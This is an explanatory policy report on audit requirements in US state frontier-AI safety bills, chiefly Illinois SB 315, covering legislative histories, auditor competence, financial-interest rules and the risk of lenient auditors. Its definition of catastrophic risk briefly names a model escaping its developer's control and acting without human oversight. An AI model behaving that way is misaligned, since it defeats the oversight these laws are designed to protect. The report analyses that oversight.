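# Third-party audit requirements in US state frontier AI safety bills

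## What is a third-party audit of an AI safety framework?

A third-party audit of an AI safety framework is an outside check on whether a company that builds very large AI models has followed its own written procedures for limiting severe risks. The company hires and pays the auditor, gives it access to internal records and publishes some version of the result. Since 2024, legislators in several US states, starting with California, have proposed requiring yearly audits by law. Illinois was the first state to enact such a requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

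### The models, the frameworks and the harms

The bills concern frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines them by two criteria. First, the system must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad range of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Second, its training must have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any used in fine-tuning, which is further training after the original run. California and New York use the same number. A computing threshold is useful because developers can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but it is a crude measure of danger, which was a main reason for a veto in California in 2024.

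The bills also differ in which companies must be audited. SB 315 places its heaviest duties, including the audit, on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, introduced in 2025 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing.

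A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework names the tests, the scores that would trigger extra precautions, the precautions themselves and the people who decide on a release. It also covers the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The term is "safety and security protocol" in HB 3506 and "frontier AI framework" in SB 315, but the documents are much the same. SB 315 lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no thresholds. The developer must itself define the point at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk.

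"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. In SB 315, as in the California and New York laws, it refers to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
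- a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- conduct without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

HB 3506 had a similar list with a threshold of 100 people. SB 315 excludes harm from information that was already publicly available and from lawful activity of the federal government. These bills do not cover a chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice or hiring software that discriminates.

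### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Publishing a framework, testing a model, auditing compliance and judging whether the framework is any good are separate activities, though accounts of these laws tend to conflate them. Suppose, for example, that a developer's framework contains a single rule on biological weapons. Before each release, staff must ask the model 200 questions about dangerous pathogens. If it answers more than 60 percent correctly, the company must hold the release until it has installed a filter that blocks such questions.

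When the company publishes this rule on its website, anyone can read it, but people outside the company still don't know whether its staff follow it.

Model evaluation is the test itself, and its result describes the model. For example, staff or outside specialists ask the model the 200 questions, and it scores 71 percent.

The compliance audit comes afterwards, and the auditor may never prompt the model. She asks for the test logs, the minutes of the release decision and proof that the filter was running on release day. If she discovers that staff tested a version from March and the company released a more capable one in May without testing again, she has found a breach, even if the May version turns out to be harmless.

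A rule is adequate if following it would keep the risk acceptably low. Assessing adequacy means asking whether 60 percent is the right line, whether the 200 questions measure what a weapon-maker would need, and whether the filter would stop someone determined. Passing a compliance audit does not show that a model is safe, because a company that had set its line at 95 percent could pass every year and still release a dangerous model.

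Specialists describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it a relatively modest check on whether a developer follows its own published framework, with no verdict on the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The law firm Cooley, advising companies on the same statute, wrote that AI audits involve substantiating judgments about model safety and demonstrating that risk mitigations work, which sounds closer to an assessment of adequacy. The statute's wording favours the modest reading, since it requires an audit "of compliance". A developer's legal duties do include reviewing the adequacy of its own mitigations before deployment, but an auditor can confirm that this review took place without agreeing with its result.

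Third-party evaluation of a model can also be confused with an audit. Under SB 315, a large developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model. This disclosure tells the public something about testing, but not whether anyone independent checked that the developer followed the rest of its framework.

How much an audit can find depends heavily on how the developer has written its rules. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights said that nobody can meaningfully audit statements like "we may also solicit external expert input", which some developers publish. No record in the company's files could show a breach. HB 3506 would have required the auditor to report any passage too unclear to check.

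Internal controls are the procedures, roles and checks a company uses to make sure its own rules are carried out. In the example, they might include a named officer who must sign before each release and a software lock that blocks a release without the signature. An auditor examines controls to judge whether the company would have caught its own mistake. The assurance level is how much confidence the auditor claims in her conclusion. Limited assurance means that she noticed nothing wrong, perhaps after interviews and a reading of the company's summaries. Reasonable assurance means that she gathered positive evidence, for instance by pulling the raw logs for a sample of releases. The SB 315 auditor reports on substantial compliance, which means that the company largely met the requirements, and lists any material deviations.

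### Why publication alone leaves a gap

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Neither requires a compliance audit, although earlier versions of both bills did.

California's legislators required developers to publish their safety frameworks because, according to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Mandatory publication helps by letting readers compare companies' frameworks. Readers can also notice when a company loosens a threshold, because it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

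Readers of the published documents cannot see whether staff did the work described. The company writes the rules, applies them, and reports on how it applied them. Internal records would show whether someone tested the right version of a model or whether a manager overrode a hold. The published documents may also have gaps, because both states allow redaction, the removal of protected information such as trade secrets or security details.

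California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. But an attorney general has to learn of a breach before suing over it. Employees may come forward, although New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York. Those reports come only after something has gone wrong, so a skipped test that caused no harm would not appear in one.

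The main argument for an audit is that an auditor with access to a company's internal records could find a test the company skipped. Cooley described audits as moving companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. However, the company still chooses its auditor, which is an obvious concern. Under one proposed alternative, a government would license or recognize private checking bodies, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

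### The California precursor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed both chambers at the end of August, was a direct precursor to the Illinois audit. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to certain expensive modifications of them. It addressed harms like those in the later bills, with the threshold set at "mass casualties", which it did not quantify, or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed largely without supervision.

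From 1 January 2026 each developer of such a model would have had to retain a third-party auditor every year for an independent audit of compliance. A state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have issued regulations for the auditors to follow. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials, and the report would have contained:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply;
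- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer would have published a redacted copy and sent the same copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full text. Auditors would have faced civil penalties for intentional or reckless violations. Several of these provisions reappear in SB 315, and the one on internal controls is repeated almost word for word.

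The California audit would have gone further than its successors in one respect, because the auditor would probably have had to form some view on whether the developer's safety protocol was adequate. The audit covered compliance with the whole section of the bill that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a protocol whose protections, if successfully implemented, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

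A protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The framework clauses in SB 53 and SB 315 don't include this requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He did not dispute that the state should act before a catastrophe, and he allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not mention the audit clause, so the veto is weak evidence of what he thought of audits.

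Newsom then convened an expert working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The version described in an earlier analysis by the same committee, *SB 53*, still included yearly audits starting in 2030.

### How a state bill becomes law

A state bill normally goes first to a committee in the chamber where it was introduced, and many bills die there without a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the whole chamber votes on it. The second chamber then repeats both steps, and if it changes the text, the first chamber has to agree. The governor can then sign or veto the bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which tracks the Illinois bill, shows that the Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May 2026, a House committee approved it 12–0 on 26 May, and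 the full House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. SB 1047 also passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators can override a veto but did not in this case, and CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a similar tracking page, lists the bill as failed.

Federal law can displace a signed state law, an effect known as preemption. SB 1047 included a one-sentence clause acknowledging this. States can also preempt laws made by their own cities and counties. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that Illinois did this in SB 315, which reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state.

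## Which state bills would require audits, and how far did each get?

Since early 2025, legislators in Illinois and Michigan have introduced four main bills that would require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois enacted one, SB 315. The other three began in the House and stalled there without a floor vote. This count excludes the California and New York bills, which lost their audit clauses before enactment.

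| Bill | Chief sponsor | Filed | Furthest stage | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3506 | Rep. Daniel Didech (Democrat) | 7 February 2025 | Second reading in the House, after a 7–4 committee vote | In the House Rules Committee since 11 April 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Rep. Sarah Lightner (Republican) | 24 June 2025 | 10–0 committee vote to send it to another committee | In the House Committee on Communications and Technology since 19 March 2026 |
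| Illinois HB 4705 | Rep. Daniel Didech (Democrat) | 29 January 2026 | Assignment to a House committee, with no recorded vote | In the House Rules Committee since 27 March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen (Democrat) | 24 January 2025; AI text from May 2026 | Governor's signature on 6 July 2026 | Law (Public Act 104-0538), with audits from 1 January 2028 |

In both states, the full chamber considers amendments at a bill's second reading and takes the final vote at the third. A bill can therefore get through a committee and appear on the floor calendar without the chamber ever voting on it.

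### Illinois HB 3506

Representative Daniel Didech filed Illinois HB3506, the first of the four audit proposals, on 7 February 2025. According to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis (*HB3506*, 2025), it would have required developers to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, and retain a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once every calendar year.

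The bill went to the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and IT on 11 March. A week later, Didech filed an amendment that formally replaced the whole text but kept most of its content, including the audit requirement. It changed "developer" to "large developer" and added to the whistleblower provisions. The amended bill would have barred large developers from stopping employees in Illinois from telling the government or their superiors about something they believed in good faith posed a critical risk. The committee adopted the amendment and approved the bill on 20 March, both by 7–4.

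The House gave the bill its second reading on 26 March and held it there. Didech filed another amendment on 8 April, but the House did not take it up. Because the bill had missed a deadline, it went back to the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor, on 11 April under House Rule 19(a). One more representative became a co-sponsor in January 2026, and there has been no further action on the bill since.

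### Michigan HB 4668

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill on 24 June 2025. It closely resembled the Illinois bill, requiring a published protocol, reports every 90 days and a yearly audit by a "reputable third-party auditor". The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would have counted a company as a large developer only if it had developed a model using at least $5 million worth of computing and, in the previous 12 months, had spent at least $100 million worth of computing on models.

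Some accounts of the bill misstate its damage threshold. The text defines a critical risk as one that would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a nonpartisan staff analysis for legislators, gives the damage figure as $1 million, and a news report by Gander Newsroom (2025) gives it as $100 million. A $1 million threshold would have extended the bill beyond catastrophes to fairly ordinary cyberattacks.

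The bill began with some advantages. Lightner chaired the Judiciary Committee, where the House first sent the bill. In July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that it had support from both parties, though the headline was pessimistic about its chances.

The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) records that all ten Judiciary Committee members present voted to report HB 4668 with the recommendation that the House refer it to the Committee on Communications and Technology. They did not recommend that the bill pass, although the committee made that recommendation for a mental health bill in the same issue of the journal. LegiPlex's tracking page, *Michigan House Bill HB4668*, lists "Report Pass" for 11 September 2025, which suggests a stronger endorsement than the journal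 records.

A week later, on 18 September, the House transferred HB 4668 from Communications and Technology to another committee, Regulatory Reform, without debating it or voting on its contents. According to the Michigan House of Representatives journal for that day, Representative Bryan Posthumus moved to take the bill away from the first committee, and the House placed it on second reading. He made the same motion for 12 other bills, on subjects that included a state bullion depository, social media accounts for minors and landlord–tenant law. The House then sent all 13 straight to other committees.

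The bill moved back to Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026, according to another tracking page, LegiList's *HB 4668*. That move was probably housekeeping too, because the landlord–tenant bill from the September batch returned to the same committee on the same day, after the same sequence of discharge, second reading and re-referral (LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538*). As of June 2026, the March referral was still the last entry for HB 4668 in LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*.

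The audit clause seems to have stayed as Lightner wrote it. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) lists the September report as "without amendment", and neither issue of the journal mentions a substitute (a replacement text). When the Judiciary Committee recommended a substitute for another bill, the House adopted it by name on 18 September. HB 4668 therefore still requires developers to start publishing protocols and hiring auditors on 1 January 2026, which has already passed. Legislators would have to change that date for the bill to work as intended.

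Michigan's HB 4668 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current legislature adjourns at the end of 2026. Unfinished bills carry over from the first year of a two-year legislature to the second, but not into the next legislature, so a member would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists the Michigan bill with the California, New York and Illinois measures as evidence of growing agreement on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. The bill is weaker evidence of agreement on audits, since the only committee vote on it was about which committee should consider it next.

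### Illinois HB 4705 and its Senate counterpart

Didech tried again on 29 January 2026 with HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill covered both catastrophic risks from frontier models and harm to children from chatbots, which legislators usually handle separately.

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan", according to its synopsis. The synopsis mentions third-party audits only for large frontier developers, so a company that offered a popular chatbot without being a large frontier developer would apparently have needed to publish a plan but not to have it audited. The attorney general would have set up a way for companies and the public to report safety incidents, and could have issued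 rules. The bill also covered whistleblowers and civil penalties.

HB 4705 did not get as far as its predecessor. The House assigned it to the Judiciary–Civil Committee on 4 March and returned it to the Rules Committee on 27 March, again under Rule 19(a), with no committee vote on record. Ten representatives became co-sponsors on 8 May, after the bill had stalled. By then the Senate had begun to revive SB 315, so they may have signed on more to show support for the subject than to advance this bill.

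The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* pairs HB 4705 with a Senate bill, SB 3261. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes SB 3261 as requiring a third-party auditor to report on compliance with the safety plans. IAPP singles out two other Illinois frontier bills from that year, SB 3312 and HB 4799, because they would have exempted from public records requests information that the attorney general obtained about critical safety incidents.

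### How SB 315 became an AI bill

For most of its time in the legislature, SB 315 had nothing to do with AI. Senator Don Harmon filed it on 24 January 2025 as an amendment to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved that version 11–0 in March 2025, so the vote appears in the AI law's history but doesn't show senators' views on AI. The bill then missed a deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 11 April 2025, the same day HB 3506 went back to the House Rules Committee.

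Reusing an old bill saved time. The Illinois constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three different days, and the Senate had already read SB 315 twice. Senators could bring it back, replace its contents and move quickly to a final vote.

The Assignments Committee released the bill on 7 May 2026. Four days later Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments, and on 12 May she took over as chief sponsor. The Executive Committee backed her first amendment 13–0 on 13 May. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, objected that he saw nothing in the audit clause to stop his next-door neighbor from serving as the auditor, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026), a report by the Chicago public broadcaster WTTW.

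Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between 19 and 21 May. WTTW reported that the changes that week clarified who could perform an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. The Executive Committee approved the second amendment 13–0 on 20 May, over continued objections from the trade group TechNet. The third and fourth went to the floor without a committee vote. On 21 May the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill 52–5. Curran became a chief co-sponsor on 27 May.

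The bill reached the House on 21 May with Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch as its sponsor. He transferred sponsorship the same day to Didech, whose own two audit bills were still in the Rules Committee. The House extended the committee deadline to 31 May, and on 25 May it voted 66–29 to suspend Rule 21, which governs advance notice of committee hearings. This procedural vote was the closest in the bill's history. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 May, and the full House did the same on 27 May.

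On 27 May, the day of the House vote, Didech filed a motion to reconsider it, which delayed the bill until he withdrew the motion on 29 May. LegiScan lists no reason for the motion and dates the bill's passage by both houses to 29 May, which explains why some sources say the legislature adopted it that day. The AI text went from filing, in Edly-Allen's first amendment, to its final vote in 16 days.

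Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it is now Public Act 104-0538. He had already said that he intended to sign it (Governing, 2026). ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), a notice from an association of Illinois counties, and Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which cites the governor's release, both give the 6 July date.

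From 1 January 2027, the act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and retain an auditor. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

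### Bills in other states

The Illinois act appears to be the only state law on frontier models that requires third-party audits. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that it was the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement. That claim is too broad if it includes city laws, because New York City already requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Several other states considered superficially similar frontier bills in 2026. IAPP groups Nebraska's LB 1083, Tennessee's HB 1898 and Utah's HB 286 with Illinois's SB 3261 because all four combined transparency duties with child-safety measures, such as a published child-protection plan. It mentions an auditor only for the Illinois bill. The Utah Legislature's official summary of HB 286, in *AI Transparency Act*, likewise describes transparency and whistleblower protections.

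It is unclear whether Massachusetts S 2630 and Minnesota SF 4509 would require audits. LegiPlex lists both as related to the Michigan bill, and the Minnesota bill shares a name with New York's RAISE Act. These connections don't settle the question, since only some versions of the New York bill included an audit requirement.

Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs state officials to study whether independent verification organizations would be feasible but does not yet require anyone to hire one.

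California legislators have also proposed audits for companion chatbots. AB 2023 and SB 1119 would require independent child-safety audits, with a report to the attorney general. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, shows that each chamber had passed one of the bills, the Senate on 19 May and the Assembly on 26 May. A developer could pass one of these audits without anyone checking its rules on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

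### Where the bills stopped

No legislature voted down any of the four main audit bills. Three stalled before their first floor vote, each because it missed a deadline or because the House kept moving it between committees. Legislative leaders and committee chairs can stop a bill by not scheduling it, so other legislators don't have to take a public position. The lack of a defeat is therefore poor evidence of support. Four members of one committee opposed HB 3506, and nobody knows how the full House would have voted.

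The stalled bills are also poor evidence that audits were the obstacle. HB 3506 contained whistleblower rights and civil penalties as well, and HB 4705 added provisions on chatbots and children. Any of these could have lost votes or made leaders hesitate, and most bills in most legislatures fail because time runs out. The California and New York bills are better evidence about audits because their audit clauses were dropped while the rest of each bill survived.

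SB 315 got past the point where the other bills had stopped. The leaders of both chambers had sponsored it at some stage, it entered the Senate calendar two readings ahead, and each chamber extended a deadline while it was pending. The votes of 52–5 and 110–0 came at the end of this process, after the text had changed to meet at least some of the complaints about the audit. They do not show how much support a newly filed audit bill could expect.

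HB 3506 and HB 4705 will lapse when the current Illinois General Assembly ends in January 2027, but Illinois already has an audit law. Of the three stalled bills, only Michigan's would extend the audit requirement to a second state.

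## Who may act as the auditor, and who pays?

Under all four bills, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The three stalled bills require the auditor to be "reputable" and have no rule on financial ties between the auditor and the developer. SB 315 instead requires competence, and it limits those ties.

| Text | Qualifications | Financial ties | Payment |
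|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3506, as introduced | "Reputable third-party auditor" | No rule | No rule |
| Illinois HB 3506, amendment of April 2025 | The same, with at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models | No rule | No rule |
| Michigan HB 4668 | The same two-expert rule | No rule | No rule |
| Illinois HB 4705 | The same two-expert rule | No rule | No rule |
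| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other | May not depend on the result |

### From "reputable" to "demonstrated competence"

As introduced, Illinois HB 3506 required only that the auditor be "reputable", and neither it nor the later bills define the word. A developer could defend almost any established firm as reputable, including one with no AI specialists. A new group of excellent safety researchers might not have a reputation yet.

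The two 2025 bills may have deliberately left out a rule on auditors' financial ties. Both HB 3506 and the Michigan Legislature's HB 4668 mention "financially disinterested" third parties in the list of what a developer's protocol must describe, but not in their requirements for auditors. Courts often assume that legislators who use a phrase in one clause and omit it from another did so on purpose. On that reading, a developer could have hired an auditor in which it owned shares.

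The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which the House never took up, would have added a requirement that the auditor employ or contract at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. HB 4668 has the same rule, as does HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. An audit can need both kinds of expertise. For example, if a company tested the March version of a model but released the May version, a compliance specialist would know which records to ask for, and a safety specialist could judge whether the two versions differed enough to need a new test.

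SB 315, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, replaces both "reputable" and the two-expert rule. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. "Demonstrated" is an improvement on "reputable" because it requires evidence rather than just a good name. The new wording is looser in other ways. It drops the compliance expert, and it requires only that the firm has hired safety experts before, whereas the earlier bills required one to work on the audit itself. Read literally, the bill would let a firm that had hired safety experts for other projects leave them off this one, although the report has to list the people involved and readers might notice.

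The literal wording also creates a problem for an expert who works alone. The act defines a "person" to include an individual, so she could apparently be the auditor, but if she has never hired anyone, she lacks the only kind of experience the clause mentions. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, avoid this problem by describing the requirement as competence "including technical expertise" in frontier model safety. Legislators probably meant that, but it isn't quite what they wrote in the statute.

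Under the final text, the next-door neighbor in John Curran's objection would need demonstrated competence, but nobody except the developer would judge it before the audit. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required", which seems to cover hiring someone unqualified. A court might therefore rule on the auditor's competence only after the audit was over.

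The act doesn't require auditors to have a license or certificate. This matters because certified auditors for this work do not exist, according to *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) by NetChoice, a technology trade association. NetChoice gave this as a reason to reject the bill, but a firm can show competence without a certificate.

### What counts as a financial interest?

SB 315 forbids a developer from retaining an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". This clearly excludes an auditing firm that owns shares in the developer and an auditing start-up in which the developer has invested. The act sets no minimum, so on a strict reading even a very small shareholding would disqualify the firm.

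Beyond those cases the rule is uncertain, because the act does not define "financial interest". The term could cover only investments, such as shares or loans, or any income that depends on staying on good terms with the other party. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, reads the ban broadly, as allowing no financial interest "other than payment for the service". That phrase is not in the act, which states the ban in one sentence and allows the developer to compensate the auditor "for its services" in the next. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* follows the statute more closely, presenting the ban and the permission to pay as separate rules.

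A California bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, made the exception for audit fees explicit. According to the Legislature's analysis, a 2025 version barred auditors from having a financial interest in the audited company other than compensation for the audit. That wording treats the audit fee as a financial interest that needs an exception. If Illinois courts also treated fees as a financial interest, income from any other work for the developer could disqualify an auditor.

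Three invented candidates show how much depends on this.

Suppose an accounting firm earns $12 million a year auditing the developer's accounts and owns no shares in the developer. If only an investment counts as a financial interest, the firm may also do the safety audit. On McDermott's reading, it probably may not, because the $12 million is payment for a different service. The narrower reading seems more natural, since people rarely describe a supplier as having a financial interest *in* its customer, but the text leaves the question open. The firm would also have to show competence in frontier model safety, which financial auditing does not give it.

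A nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and gets free access to them from the developer, would have little trouble showing technical competence. Access needed for the audit can't disqualify it, because the act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Free access for the nonprofit's other research is worth money, but it probably falls outside the ban because it gives the nonprofit no share in the developer's profits. The developer could still withdraw that access after a critical report. It is unclear whether doing so would break the rule against making payment depend on the result, since free access may not be a "payment".

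The act might not bar a consultancy from auditing a developer in which one of its partners holds shares. The ban would clearly apply if the consultancy itself held the shares, but the act names the "third party", meaning the auditing organization, and does not mention its partners or staff. It also requires the report to disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit". That requirement would have little purpose if every personal conflict already disqualified the firm, so the act seems to allow at least some people with conflicts to take part. A partner who works on the audit would have to disclose her shares. If she stays off it, the act does not clearly require anyone to mention them. A court could still treat a partner's holding as the firm's own, particularly in a small partnership.

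The act's revenue test covers a developer's affiliates (companies under common control with it), but its ban on financial interests does not mention them. So it is unclear whether an auditor may own shares in the developer's parent company, or whether a developer may hire an auditor in which a sister company has invested.

### Stricter wording in Massachusetts and New York

Legislators in two other states have since proposed more detailed independence rules. The Massachusetts rule is in an amendment to an economic development bill, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The Senate adopted the amendment, according to *Economic Development Bill*, a summary on state senator Will Brownsberger's website. In August 2026 the House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to it, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).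 Ryan reports that OpenAI's objections concern the frequent outside evaluations of models that the amendment would also require, and mentions no complaint about the independence rule.

The amendment copies Illinois's competence clause almost word for word but replaces the ban on financial interests. The auditor could have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates. It would also have to reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with safeguards in the contract to help ensure this. Before accepting the work, the auditor would have to certify its independence in writing to the developer and the attorney general. The certificate would list its funding for the engagement, its other current or recent work for the developer or its affiliates, and any other facts that might reasonably bear on its independence.

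This wording would affect the nonprofit most. An organization whose research would stop without free access from the developer looks operationally dependent, even if the developer has never paid it. The accounting firm might still qualify, because $12 million is a small part of a large firm's income, but it would have to report the work to the attorney general. The consultancy would probably have to report its partner's shares. A strict rule on dependence could therefore exclude a specialist group with relevant experience while admitting a large firm that has to hire people with that experience.

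In New York, *Senate Bill 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a tracking page that reproduces the text and the sponsor's memo, listed the bill as still in committee. The bill would bar developers and verifiers from having a "financial stake" in each other, a phrase that suggests ownership more strongly than "financial interest" does. It would also forbid payment that depends on the result and bar the developer's affiliates from serving as verifiers. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by a state office. The office would look for expertise in both corporate compliance and model safety, as the two-expert rule did, and for an ability to handle conflicts of interest.

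### Does paying the auditor buy leniency?

An auditor has a reason to go easy on a client that can replace it. Developers prefer clean reports, and not only to avoid embarrassment. Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. Suppose a safety audit pays $2 million a year and the auditor reports that the developer skipped a test. The developer can pay the full fee and hire another firm the next year. SB 315 prohibits making any payment depend on the audit's results, but it doesn't stop a developer from changing auditors because it disliked those results.

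This is worse because few companies meet SB 315's computing and revenue thresholds, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to find another. An accounting firm that also audited the developer's accounts would risk losing both contracts, worth a total of $14 million a year on these invented figures.

An auditor can be lenient without lying. Under SB 315, the auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" and which deviations were "material", and both terms leave room for judgment. A lenient auditor could mention a skipped test to the company privately and leave it out of the report as too minor. An outsider would find that much harder to detect than a false statement.

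In his memo for the New York bill, Gounardes argues that large developers already have their financial statements audited and that the bill applies the same logic to safety plans. The comparison supports having audits, but it doesn't resolve the worry that auditors will be lenient, because companies generally choose and pay their financial auditors too. Gounardes also argues that developers have an incentive to cut corners on safety when they think their rivals are doing so. A developer that believes its rivals have found undemanding auditors could likewise have an incentive to look for one.

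Defenders of client-paid audits can reply that a careless auditor would damage its own reputation, and that developers would have no reason to hire an auditor whose clean reports nobody believed. SB 315 strengthens this incentive somewhat by requiring the lead auditor to sign the report and the report to list everyone involved. If a developer caused a disaster soon after a clean audit, the public would know who had conducted it. But reputation works only when mistakes are discovered, and a skipped test that harms nobody may never be noticed. The Massachusetts amendment would let the attorney general publish ratings of auditors, based partly on their record of finding material risks or deficiencies. Those ratings could reward tough auditors without waiting for a disaster, although they would also draw on feedback from developers.

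Disclosure is another partial remedy. Readers who know about a conflict can discount the report, and an auditor who must disclose one may prefer to avoid it. The SB 315 report must describe the conflicts of the people involved and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts, but the act does not expressly require the report to state the fee or list the firm's other work for the developer. The information also comes after the audit, when it is too late to choose another auditor. Under the Massachusetts amendment, the attorney general would receive it before the work began.

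The rules on fees address the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report, but they still let a developer pay a generous flat fee that the auditor would like to earn again. Massachusetts would limit pay to "reasonable market rates" and have the attorney general provide public funding or arrange pooled funding, if legislators appropriated the money. Pooled funding would weaken the link between the auditor's income and a particular client, but the developer would still choose the auditor, so an auditor that wanted the next contract would still have to please the developer. Experiments in other industries have tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

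### Rotation, other services and former staff

SB 315 does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, so one firm, and even one lead auditor, could audit the developer every year indefinitely. Regular rotation would bring in someone with no stake in defending earlier reports, and it would limit how much future income an auditor could lose by being strict. But a new auditor needs time to understand the developer's systems, and if only a few firms can do the work, the developer may soon run out of eligible firms.

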